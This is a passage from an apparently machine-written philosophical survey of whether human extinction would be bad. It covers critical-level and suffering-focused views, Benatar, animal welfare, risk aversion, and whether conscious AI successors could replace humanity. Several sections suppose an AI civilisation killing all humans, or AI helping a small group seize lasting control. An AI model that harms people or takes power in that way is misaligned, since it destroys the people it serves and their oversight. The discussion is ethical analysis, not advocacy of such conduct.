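Anyone unsure whether to accept a critical-level view may still have to give it some weight. Mogensen shows that people who average the verdicts of the total view and a critical-level view, weighted by their confidence in each, behave roughly as if the critical level lay between zero and that view's level. With 60% confidence in the total view and 40% in a critical level of 5, the effective level is 2. Mogensen knows of no plausible view that has a negative critical level and counts an added life the same however many others exist, so this kind of uncertainty can only make the future look worse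 than it does on the total view.

### Benatar's asymmetry

To argue that coming into existence is always a harm, Benatar compares existing with never existing, and treats pain and pleasure differently:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing because it avoids pain, and that the missed pleasure is no loss because nobody exists to miss it. Coming into existence therefore has a disadvantage and no advantage, in his view, and would be a harm even if the life were blissful except for a single pinprick.

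Many philosophers reject Benatar's table. Nobody feels sorry for the happy people who might have lived on Mars, but nobody celebrates the pain they never felt either. If an absent pleasure is merely "not bad" because it deprives no one, it seems fair to call an absent pain merely "not good" because it relieves no one. Benatar replies that his version explains the procreation asymmetry, but others explain it differently, for example by saying that people have stronger duties not to harm than to benefit.

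Mogensen argues that Benatar's conclusion doesn't follow even if his table is right. Benatar allows that a life of mild pleasure with no pain would be no worse than never existing. Suppose such a life is worth 1 in each half, and the same person could instead have a life worth 5 in the first half and −1 in the second. This life seems better for her. But if it is better than a life that is no worse than never existing, it can't be worse than never existing. To reject this argument, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever better for a person to accept some pain for the sake of greater happiness at another time.

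The same reasoning undermines the argument that the procreation asymmetry favours extinction. Ann exists in all three of these outcomes.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Two mildly good lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life and one very good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The asymmetry implies that adding two good lives doesn't make things worse, so the second outcome isn't worse than the first. The third outcome is plausibly better than the second, since Cara gains more than Ben loses. So the third isn't worse than the first, even though it contains a life not worth living. Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore needn't conclude that a few miserable people would make a long human future worse than none.

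Benatar also argues that people overrate their lives because they remember good times better than bad ones and get used to their troubles. If he is right, the surveys overstate how good people's lives are. People surely make some mistakes of this kind. But someone who gets used to a disability may really become happier, rather than just misjudge how unhappy she is. The skipping studies also depend less on memory, because participants judge the present moment, and the results still showed more good than bad.

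### Animals

On the total view, a judgment about humanity's future has to take into account the animals that people farm, displace or protect. According to the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Alison Mood and colleagues estimate that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated in 2018 that three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish are alive at any time for each person.

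Some philosophers think the treatment of animals counts heavily against human survival. Paul Taylor, who held that every living thing has moral status, wrote in 1981 that from the point of view of the whole community of life, human extinction would most likely deserve a hearty "Good riddance!" Todd May argued in 2018 that there is "too much torment wreaked upon too many animals", that this will probably increase, and that people should therefore take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. Taylor's argument covers forests and wetlands as well as animals. May's depends on suffering, so it would be much weaker if people stopped farming animals cruelly.

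It also depends on how bad the animals' lives are. Chickens raised for meat, called broilers, grow so top-heavy that they spend most of the day lying down, often in dirty litter that gives them blisters and sores. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average factory-farmed animal probably has a life not worth living. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk reviewed American broiler farms and concluded that they do not cause suffering on a large scale. They pointed out that the birds have plenty of food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter. But the death rate shows little about how the other birds feel, since a bird can survive to slaughter in constant discomfort.

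On the usual total view, enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of wonderful ones. Mogensen describes a version that avoids this by scoring each life on two scales, one for higher goods such as friendship and understanding and one for ordinary pleasures and pains. The lower scale matters only when two outcomes tie on the higher one. If chickens score zero on the higher scale and slightly below zero on the lower one, no number of them could outweigh a population of people rich in higher goods. But this version also implies that no amount of pain could outweigh those goods, which is hard to believe if the pain is severe.

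Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that for every person there are 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Many species produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon starve or get eaten, and some writers conclude from this that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued for this view with a mathematical model in 1995, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff found a mistake in it, and the corrected model doesn't settle the question. Early death also need not involve much suffering, since a newly hatched fish may feel very little before a predator eats it.

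Nobody knows whether the average wild animal has a life worth living, and the answer determines whether humanity's effects on wildlife are good or bad. Mogensen cites studies that found that the number of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over four decades, and the number of marine vertebrates by 22%. In about a billion years, the brightening Sun will destroy the biosphere unless someone with advanced technology prevents it. People might also take wildlife to other planets.

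| Effect of human survival | If wild lives are good on balance | If wild lives are bad on balance |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wild animals now | Counts against survival | Counts for survival |
| The biosphere outlasts the brightening Sun | Counts for survival | Counts against survival |
| Wildlife spreads to other planets | Counts for survival | Counts against survival |

A critical level makes the right-hand column more likely to apply, because animals with slightly good lives would fall below it. Charles Blackorby and his co-authors suggest a lower critical level for animals with less sense of their own past and future. Mogensen points out that this brings back the repugnant conclusion, since a large enough number of barely contented ants would then be better than any number of flourishing people.

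The result also depends on how much each animal counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled a future in which people much like us settle space and take animals with them. That future is good on balance if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a person's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth as much as a person under the first rule but a hundredth as much under the second, which is enough for the suffering of wild animals to outweigh the happiness of people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that changing several other uncertain assumptions could reverse the answer again.

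### From the present to the future

Near the end of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit asked again whether the good in human history will outweigh the bad. He leaned towards yes, writing that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen observes that "might" is a much weaker claim than "will".

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a future people deliberately shape is more likely to be very good than very bad. They argue that more powerful technology will let people shape the world more closely to their wishes, and that few people want others to suffer. Factory farmers, for example, want cheap meat, and the suffering is a side effect. If laboratories can grow meat more cheaply, the suffering will disappear even if no one becomes kinder. Future people will probably value some of the things we value and be indifferent to others, but they are unlikely to aim at exactly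 what we think is bad.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reject a simpler reason for optimism, that humanity should survive now because later generations will know more and can always decide to stop. In most of the bad futures they foresee, indifferent or malicious people are in control and wouldn't choose to stop. Overall, they judge that reducing the risk of extinction ranges from neutral on some moral views to extremely good on others. They base this partly on side effects, such as the international cooperation that work on these risks often encourages.

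The argument is plausible for cruelty but less so for indifference. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the harm people did would have been badly wrong about animals, because industrial farming was about to expand enormously. If conscious computer programs turn out to be useful, people might treat them as mere tools too.

A more sceptical response is that nobody can know whether the distant future will be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. If forecasts fail that quickly, claims about welfare in a million years may be worthless. Someone with no evidence either way might then treat good and bad futures as equally likely, making the expected value of the distant future zero. The only value in preventing extinction would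 then be saving the people who would die in it, and *Axiological Cluelessness* finds that some global health charities would do more good for the same money.

This argument works only if the balance is almost exact. Suppose that a future of 100 trillion lives has a 50.1% chance of being good and a 49.9% chance of being equally bad. Its expected value is still that of 200 billion good lives, about 24 times the number of people alive today. The claim that people rarely aim at suffering would tip the balance that far even for someone who found it only slightly convincing. But an equally small tilt the other way would make extinction look just as desirable, so the argument from future lives relies on a guess about which way the balance tilts.

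### Whether happiness can make up for suffering

These estimates assume that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Suffering-focused views deny this, or require far more happiness to offset suffering than the total view does. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain and that the aim should be the least avoidable suffering for all. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this aim would make a hero of anyone who killed the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Mogensen adds that the killing would have to include every creature that can suffer, since human extinction alone might increase the suffering of other animals.

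A more moderate view gives special weight only to extreme suffering. Many people say they would refuse a week of the worst possible torture, however long and happy their life would be afterwards. If they are right to refuse, it is hard to see why a vast and happy future should make up for the torture of people who get none of the happiness. A future with trillions of people will almost certainly include some such cases. The total view also implies, disturbingly, that a world of very happy people is worse than one where a larger number live in unrelieved agony, as long as enough others have lives barely worth living.

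This view faces a version of the puzzle that Fanciullo raised about humanity's value. If some amount of happiness can make up for a headache but none can make up for torture, then somewhere between them there must be a pain that happiness can outweigh and a very slightly worse one that it can't. Intuitions on both sides are also suspect. People are bad at imagining enormous amounts of happiness, so they may underestimate what could make up for a week of torture. But evolution favours creatures that want to go on living no matter what they endure, and this may make people too willing to believe that suffering is worth it.

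Even someone who accepts the view has reasons not to try to hasten extinction. A war or a plague would cause extreme suffering, and a failed attempt could leave survivors in a crueller world. They would do better to work on making the worst futures less likely, which people with other values could also support.

### Whether humanity is too risky a gamble

Richard Pettigrew argues that extinction can be preferable even if happiness and suffering count equally and the future is good in expectation. He starts from Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which allows a cautious person to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. Buchak thinks we should be very cautious when our choices mainly affect future people, because we don't know what risks they would accept.

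Pettigrew's model has four possible futures, with values in years of very happy life:

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |
| Middling | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction this century | 1% | 10⁴ |

In an ordinary expected value calculation, the happy future adds about 10¹⁴ to the value of survival, the miserable one subtracts 10¹², and the middling one adds 10¹¹. The total is about 9.9 × 10¹³, vastly more than the value of extinction.

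A cautious person following Buchak's theory starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight such as the square of the probability of doing at least that well. With that weight, the chance of a long and happy future counts as 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in 100,000, so that future contributes only 10⁹. The chance of avoiding the miserable future falls from 1 − 10⁻⁷ to about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷, which doubles the miserable future's contribution to −2 × 10¹². Survival is then worth about −1.9 × 10¹², so extinction is better. Much milder caution gives the same result, since raising the probabilities to any power above about 1.38 is enough.

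Mogensen doubts that people must be so cautious on behalf of future generations. Under Buchak's principle, we should respect the risk attitudes of the people our choices affect, but if someone will exist only under some outcomes of a choice, the gamble has no well-defined value for her. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* adds that our choices can change future people's attitudes to risk, and that a cautious person might do better to reduce the dangers humanity will face than to end humanity.

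Mogensen also argues that caution matters less when we are uncertain how much welfare the rest of the universe contains. Suppose a cautious person weights each possible gain above the worst outcome by the square of its probability. She can have 2 units of welfare for certain, or an even chance of 1 or 4. The gamble is worth 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75 to her, so she takes the 2 units. Now suppose the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Applying her rule to the final totals, she values the safe option at 5.4 and the gamble at 5.57, so she takes the gamble. Her choice changes because the total is now uncertain whichever option she picks.

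The background population is a much larger source of uncertainty, since life elsewhere might contain vast amounts of happiness or suffering. Mogensen assigns a 60% chance that there is none, a 20% chance that it is worth 10²⁵ and a 20% chance that it is worth −10²⁵. Survival then beats extinction in Pettigrew's model even for someone who raises probabilities to the power of 21. Mogensen's numbers, like Pettigrew's, are illustrative. It is also odd that possible suffering among distant aliens should strengthen the case for human survival. Someone who thinks caution should apply only to what we can affect will reject Mogensen's reply.

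### Survival and the quality of the future

Even if survival is good in expectation, it may not be the best thing to work on. MacAskill argues this in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research group Forethought, some co-written with Fin Moorhouse. He divides the value of the future into two factors: the chance that humanity survives, and how good the future is if it does, measured as a share of the best future people could realistically achieve.

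Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the future, if humanity survives, would be 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these numbers, perfecting the future would gain 36 times as much as guaranteeing survival.

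MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the figure of 10% even for a world with no poverty or disease. They argue that a single moral mistake could lose most of the value of a future that otherwise looked wonderful. If people in a rich and peaceful civilisation mistreated trillions of conscious machines, their future might be little better than nothing, or much worse. They could also spread across the galaxy but leave most of it unused, which would be a huge loss on the total view. Someone who thinks extra happy lives add less value when there are already many would see less loss in the unused space, and might put the quality of the future closer to 90%. The gain from survival is then 18 points and the gain from quality is 8, so survival matters more.

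Where a donor should give depends on more than how much is at stake. Improving a vaccine programme may be much easier than influencing the values of people thousands of years from now, and most attempts to influence those values may have no lasting effect. MacAskill thinks the effects of some choices made this century could last, for example if advanced artificial intelligence let a small group take control of the world and keep it. Preventing that would also reduce existential risk, which includes the risk of a permanent dystopia.

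## What would have to survive: the species, persons or values

If conscious machines replaced us and lived far happier lives than ours, then on the total view this would be an improvement. Many people would say that humanity had lost everything, however happy the machines were. To decide who is right, we need to know what people mean by "humanity" when they say that nothing could make up for its loss.

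There are at least four candidates:

- *The species*: members of *Homo sapiens*.
- *Human-like minds*: beings who think and feel much as we do, whatever their bodies are made of.
- *An endorsed line of descent*: whoever descends from us through changes that people had good reason to accept.
- *Valuable lives*: any beings whose lives have value.

Defining humanity narrowly, as the species *Homo sapiens*, makes it easy to show that humanity is irreplaceable but hard to explain why that matters. No machine could belong to the species, but someone who mourns the species still has to say what was good about it. If the answer is love, art and understanding, other beings might have those too.

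### How values shape the definition

To show that what counts as humanity's survival depends on our values, Finneron-Burns imagines three disasters that leave *Homo sapiens* alive. In one, a single couple survives but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone lives in misery, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny. She suspects most people would say humanity had ended in all three cases, which would mean they care about more than the species' survival.

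They seem to care about what humans can do, such as reasoning, making discoveries and living well together. But machines might do all of this too, perhaps for longer and with less pain. Finneron-Burns therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By her definition, humanity would be extinct if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we can.

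Making flourishing part of the definition has odd results. If a tyranny made everyone miserable for a century and then collapsed, humanity would have died out and come back. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived but temporarily lost much of what makes its survival worth wanting. Bostrom avoids the problem by classifying a future in which a few people live miserably as an existential catastrophe, without calling it extinction.

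Mogensen describes a distant future in which the human species has ended but much else survives. No human bodies remain, but billions of *emulated minds* run on computers. They derive from scans of people who lived long before, and each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. This future seems very different from a dead planet, and Mogensen suggests that these people may be human in a meaningful sense.

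He contrasts two ways of deciding who counts. People who want to conserve humanity as something valuable that already exists will ask how closely future people resemble us in mind and body. People who care about which values will guide the future can accept descendants who are nothing like us, provided they became that way for good reasons. Our present values are surely mistaken in places, but improving them might still be better than leaving the future to nature or to some other species.

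These tests can give different results. Our descendants may change their minds through free choice and open argument for 10,000 years and become too strange to count as human-like, even though we could endorse every step. If a government secretly makes each generation slightly more obedient, people may stay very like us for a long time, but nobody would endorse what was happening to them.

### Five ways to be replaced

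The following table applies the four definitions to five possible futures. In each case with conscious successors, assume that their lives are good.

| What happens | The species | Human-like minds | Endorsed line of descent | Valuable lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People gradually enhance themselves | Eventually ends | Survive if the changes are modest | Survives if people had good reason for each change | Survive |
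| Everyone becomes an emulation | Ends | Survive if emulations are conscious | Survives if people had good reason to do it | Survive if emulations are conscious |
| Conscious AI kills everyone and flourishes | Ends | Survive only if the AI thinks and feels as we do | Ends | Survive |
| Humans freely stop having children, and conscious AI carries on | Ends | Survive only if the AI thinks and feels as we do | Survives if the AI counts as our descendant | Survive |
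| Machines without experience replace us | Ends | End | Ends | End, on most views |

The answer for emulation also depends on what happens to individual people. If an emulation is the same person as the human whose brain was scanned, nobody has died. If it is only a copy, and the scan destroys the brain, then emulating everyone would kill 8 billion people and leave only their copies. In a discussion at Econlib (2016), one reader asked how terrible it would be to wake up tomorrow and find that everyone was now in a computer, with an unchanged mind and a cheap robot body. It is hard to say what these people would have lost, but the reader assumed that those who wake up are the same people as before, not copies.

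Gradual change can raise a similar question even when nobody dies. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* discusses Nicholas Agar's distinction between what makes someone the same person over time and what makes her survival valuable. Suppose a drug made a woman brilliant but left her indifferent to her old friends. She might still be the same person, but she would have lost much of what she had wanted to live for.

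The "most views" in the last row hold that a being must have experiences to matter morally. Mogensen notes that some philosophers think having preferences may be enough, even if having them involves no experience. On their view, a machine civilisation with aims but no feelings might still matter.

Knowing what has survived isn't enough to tell whether the change was bad, because the total view, Cohen's conservatism and equivalence views imply very different verdicts on the same five futures.

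| What happens | Total view | Cohen's conservatism | Equivalence views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual enhancement | Good if it raises total welfare | A loss if valuable human traits disappear | Not bad if nobody suffers or dies early |
| Emulation | Good if it raises total welfare | A loss of embodied human life, and of people if emulations are copies | Bad only if it causes suffering or kills people |
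| Conscious AI kills everyone | Good if the AI's welfare is great enough | A loss of everyone alive and of humanity | Terrible |
| Conscious AI follows a voluntary end | Good if it raises total welfare | A loss of humanity, though a much better successor might outweigh it | Not bad if nobody suffers or dies early |
| Machines without experience | A loss of all later human welfare | A loss of humanity | Depends only on how the humans came to an end |

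On an equivalence view, our extinction is equally bad whether or not the machines that follow us are conscious. Many people will find this hard to accept, since a galaxy full of joy seems better than one full of unfeeling machines.

The total view has the opposite problem, because it gives so little weight to how humanity ends. Suppose an AI civilisation murdered all 8 billion people alive today and replaced humanity. With 12,500 future people for each person alive today, the AI civilisation would need only 0.01% more welfare than the human future it replaced for the gain to outweigh all the welfare the victims would have had in the rest of their lives. A total utilitarian has strong practical reasons not to gamble on this, but would have to call it a better outcome.

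Cohen's conservatism avoids both results, but it is less clear about gradual enhancement. In *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013), Pugh and colleagues developed his remarks into an argument against enhancing people and concluded that it fails. Their conclusion seems right for modest changes. Glasses and vaccines change people without destroying anything worth conserving, and a treatment that slowed ageing might help conserve the people who took it.

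### Terminal and final extinction

Torres (Salon, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of extinction that people often confuse. *Terminal extinction* would occur if *Homo sapiens* died out forever. *Final extinction* would occur if that happened and we left no successors. Both would occur if everyone stopped having children in a world without advanced machines, but only terminal extinction would occur if conscious machines took our place.

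This is why, as Torres warns, people who all oppose "human extinction" can reach conflicting conclusions about which futures are best.

Torres also charges that some people who worry about existential risk don't mean terminal extinction when they say "extinction". Finneron-Burns makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, Ord and others, who seem to her to care about what humans can do and not about humans at all. There is some evidence for this. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. The organisers of one online debate defined extinction as the human population falling to zero without a morally valuable successor. A participant asked whether it would count as extinction if everyone died and one small part of an AI system had a little moral value. Under the organisers' definition, it seems it wouldn't.

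Bostrom's definition fits the charge only partly. He defines humanity as intelligent life that began on Earth, so if a superintelligent machine killed everyone, humanity in his sense would not be extinct. But his definition of existential risk also covers the permanent loss of *desirable* development. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a technologically advanced future society in which nobody is conscious. *Unpicking Extinction*, a post surveying views on extinction, gives this as an example of what he wants to avoid. Such a society might count as a successor, but Bostrom would still think almost everything of value was gone.

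Critics often quote Bostrom's statement that the end of the biological species need not be a catastrophe. The passage is about humans evolving or modifying themselves, and he adds that whether the change would be desirable depends on what we became. He doesn't say that it would be acceptable for machines to kill us, and his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence counts only the interests of people who exist now.

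Ord would extend "humanity" only to new moral agents, and it is doubtful that an AI that murdered everyone would count as one. He also gives weight to the people who would die in a catastrophe, so he can object to terminal extinction on their behalf.

So these writers care about more than final extinction. But neither of their definitions gives a reason to object if humans peacefully give way to good successors. Someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive should know this before relying on their arguments. Other researchers define extinction by the species alone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say that it occurs when no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. They treat the permanent loss of human influence as a separate catastrophe, which could happen even if people stayed alive and prosperous.

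### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Some philosophers think we should welcome good successors. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that once people can create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, using fewer resources, humanity should let itself die out to make room for them. He doesn't want anyone to force people into this or ask them to kill themselves. Humans could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last.

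Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to build minds with any morally important feature that ours have, including consciousness. He also assumes that they could leave out many of our faults, because they could aim directly at good lives. Evolution instead favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits were good for them, so we grow old and ill, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly.

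Shiller's moral premise is that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this takes comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. He defends it with an example about climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to cause severe warming for a small economic gain, although many of the people who suffered from it would never have existed otherwise. We can't explain this judgement by saying that we made those people worse off. Shiller thinks the natural explanation is that we should choose a future with more well-being over one with less, and the same reason supports choosing the artificial beings.

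This argument doesn't rely on the total view. Someone who sees no value in adding happy people may still think that, if somebody is going to exist, it should be somebody with a good life. Humans who choose between human and artificial children are choosing who will exist. So Shiller's argument for letting the species end could persuade people who aren't persuaded by the argument from future lives.

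One alternative is to improve humans. Shiller replies that it is probably easier to design a good mind from scratch than to repair an evolved one, and that humans would still need farmland and living space. Some people value humanity because it adds to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do. He also says we could keep a small number of humans.

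This last concession is more important than Shiller suggests. Suppose the Earth's resources could support either 10 billion human lives in a century, with a welfare of 50 each, or 100 billion artificial lives, with a welfare of 80 each. Replacing all humans would raise total welfare from 500 billion to 8 trillion. Reserving 1% of the resources for humans would keep 100 million of them and lower that total by less than 1%. So Shiller's reasoning supports giving artificial beings most of the Earth, but it gives very little reason to end humanity. Anyone who thinks Frick might be right about humanity's final value has good reason to accept that small loss.

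The last humans could also lose more than Shiller allows. He says their artificial children would keep them company, but Scheffler's worry would still apply to some of them. A physicist might be glad to leave her work to brilliant machines, but a medical researcher would have no future patients.

Shiller thinks sceptics have three natural ways to resist his conclusion. They can doubt that we could create artificial minds or know that we had done so, find something irreplaceable in humans, or deny that we owe much to future generations. He finds the doubt about artificial minds very reasonable, but it is a precarious basis for resisting because later discoveries about consciousness might remove it.

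### Whether replacement would be a cosmic loss

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, makes a more limited claim about replacement that nobody chose. He says AI killing everyone would be a devastating tragedy, and he doesn't want AI to replace anyone by force. But he denies that the loss would be astronomical, as it is in Bostrom's calculations, because AI could build the vast civilisation that humans would have built. He concludes that we should stop treating even a tiny reduction in extinction risk as worth any harm to people alive today, such as the deaths of patients whom AI might have helped to cure.

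On the total view, the answer depends on how the two civilisations compare in value. The economist Robin Hanson, accused of indifference in the Econlib discussion, replied that an event that cut the value of the universe's future from 5.0 to 4.9 would be a huge harm, because the total is so large. On Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, that 2% fall equals 200 trillion lives, or 25,000 for each person alive today. Barnett therefore has to show that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one, not merely valuable, or that we have no idea which would be better.

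There are several reasons to expect it to be worse. One is that AI systems might behave intelligently without being conscious. Qureshi and Wiblin, introducing an interview with Mogensen recorded in December 2025, say that we could be badly mistaken about what it takes for an AI to matter morally. They are thinking of AI systems that exist alongside us, but the mistake would be worse if machines that felt nothing replaced us. *Unpicking Extinction* reports that supporters of *effective accelerationism*, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, expect conscious machines to outcompete unconscious ones. The post finds little support for the physical theory behind this view.

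Successors might also be conscious but care about the wrong things. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between AI systems could favour selfish ones that lack the family ties and moral norms that restrain people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, doesn't insist that biological humans survive. He fears that most possible AI designs would leave the universe with very little of what makes a future worth wanting. Barnett can reply that humans have run factory farms and might mistreat other minds on a far larger scale. This is a fair point, so defenders of human control need some reason to think people will do better than machines.

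Even moderate doubt leaves a very large expected loss. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the successors would be conscious, and that their civilisation would then be half as good as ours. Its expected value would be a quarter of ours, so replacement would mean an expected loss equivalent to three-quarters of those 10¹⁶ lives. Uncertainty is also a reason to wait, because replacement is irreversible and humans could still choose it later. Barnett correctly replies that people die while we wait, but on the total view the loss from a delay is small by comparison.

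### The people killed, and taking their side

A reader of *Unpicking Extinction* commented that he would struggle to see anyone who murdered him as a worthy successor, though he saw nothing bad in humanity gradually turning into something else. The killing would clearly wrong its victims, and good lives for the killers wouldn't make up for it. But that wouldn't make the lives of the killers' descendants worthless. Many people alive today descend from conquerors, and their happiness still counts. If a civilisation began by killing 8 billion people who wanted to live, though, that would be a reason to doubt that it would treat its own weaker members well.

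Other people object to replacement simply because they are human. Critics call this *speciesism*, giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Hanson mocked the idea that only creatures made of the right kind of atom can be conscious or matter morally.

Bernard Williams defended this attachment in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought people could rationally favour humans because humans are important to us, without believing that humans are important to the universe. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that their part of the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that a human who weighed the aliens' case impartially would be making a mistake, and should be asked which side they are on.

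He also rejected the comparison with racism. Racists usually invent facts about the people they despise, for instance that they are stupid or dangerous, because skin colour alone doesn't sound like a reason. "She's a human being" works as a reason for helping someone without any such invention. This is true, but it doesn't settle what we may do to outsiders, just as a mother's right to save her own child first doesn't permit her to poison the neighbours' children to improve his prospects.

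Finneron-Burns uses Williams's view to explain why her definition includes human bodies. It may not matter from a cosmic point of view whether humans or robots write symphonies, but it can matter to us. She concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humanity to go extinct. That conclusion is stronger than her argument supports. A childless woman may have a special reason to want children of her own and still be glad that other people's children will flourish after she dies.

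It is also unclear whether the people we feel attached to must belong to our species. If a man's wife became an emulation and still remembered their wedding and laughed at his jokes, he would probably feel closer to her than to a stranger with a human body. People feel this kind of loyalty to particular individuals because of their shared history, and they could feel it toward some artificial successors, particularly ones that people had raised.

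Partiality gives humans a reason to prevent terminal extinction, including the peaceful kind, without claiming that we are better than our successors. But it can't support Bostrom's vast sums, which depend on counting welfare impartially. In *A good exit*, Toby Handfield takes a view close to Lenman's, that the main reasons for keeping the species going are partial. He expects impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening the species' end. Our descendants may then face a possibly tragic conflict between what they care about and what would be best overall.

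### The dispute over AI successors

The debate has become more heated as AI has improved. Barnett accuses people who want to pause AI of undervaluing people alive today, because some of them have told him that a pause could be worth it even if billions died without the medicine AI would have brought. He also doubts that the future humans they hope to protect would ever exist, since people are unlikely to stay the same over very long periods. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because people who change themselves over thousands of years may still belong to a line of descent that we could endorse, unlike machines that killed us.

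Torres criticises the idea of artificial successors, and warned in The Nation in July 2026 that many people are getting used to a push to digitise everything, including humanity. In 2025, Torres had used the term "digital eugenics" for the kind of project explored by the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who discuss creating artificial descendants. A published reply objected that Lavazza and Vilaça don't propose to replace anyone. They ask whether, if extinction were imminent and unavoidable, it would be better to leave behind silicon-based beings that carry on some of what is valuable in humans than to do nothing.

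That case separates the value of having successors from the wrong of replacing people, because humans will die out whatever they do and building the machines would displace nobody. Someone with a further-loss view has a clear reason to build them, since they could save part of what extinction would otherwise destroy. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, doesn't recognize this further loss and so lacks that reason. A conservative could also approve, as a museum director might save a plaster cast from a fire if the statue itself could not be saved.

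These writers disagree mainly about values, but most public argument about AI and extinction seems to be about something else. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers have appeared. They used several language models to break down what the guests said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for conflicting premises in each pair.

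| Type of disagreement | Share of root disagreements about existential risk | Share expected from the premises used |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

A "root" disagreement is one that would remain if the pair settled their other differences. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible. The remaining 4% or so concerned definitions. Values made up a larger share when guests discussed AI and human relationships and disagreed about whether a friendship with a machine could be genuine. That topic had only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, so the difference could be due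 to chance.

Podcast guests aren't a random sample of people who think about AI, and the method relies on language models to fill in what speakers leave unsaid. Koçak and colleagues report that 42.5% of the premises about values were implicit. Two people reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, which is reassuring. But two guests who call extinction unacceptable can seem to agree when one means the end of *Homo sapiens* and the other means a future without valuable minds. The difference would only show if someone asked them about humanity being replaced by successors.

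## Whether other intelligent life could take humanity's place

A successor that neither descends from humans nor was built by them might evolve on Earth after we are gone, or come from another star. This possibility matters most for Ord's argument in *The Precipice* that humanity's cosmic significance is a reason to protect it. If humans are the only moral agents that will ever arise, then after they die out nobody will act for moral reasons, protect what is good in the universe, or try to make the universe better.

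In Ord's argument, being alone would raise humanity's instrumental value but leave its final value unchanged. The only doctor on a remote island may be ordinary, but the islanders would lose far more if she drowned than a city would if it lost one of its thousands of doctors. If astronomers discovered a civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy, no human life would become less worth living. Ord's argument therefore depends on the irreplaceable claim only as a prediction about who else will exist. It doesn't depend on the human claim, because any other moral agents could fill the same role.

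### Being alone and being irreplaceable

Even if humanity is the only civilisation in the universe today, another might evolve on Earth in 100 million years and take its place. Many other civilisations could also exist now but be too far away to replace humanity. The expansion of space carries very distant galaxies away so fast that nothing leaving them now could ever reach us, so a civilisation there could never settle the Milky Way, however long it lasted.

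Another civilisation of moral agents would weaken Ord's argument, because moral agency would outlast us. But it would make no difference to the argument from future lives, because its people would live whether or not humanity survived. Others could make up for the future lives lost in our extinction only by using the planets and stars that humans would have used.

If the universe is infinite, which cosmologists can't rule out, other moral agents very probably exist somewhere. Ord's argument would then have to be limited to the part of the universe that humans could affect. It would still be a serious argument, since on many views it would be a great loss if billions of galaxies contained nobody to care what happens in them.

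### How likely it is that we are alone

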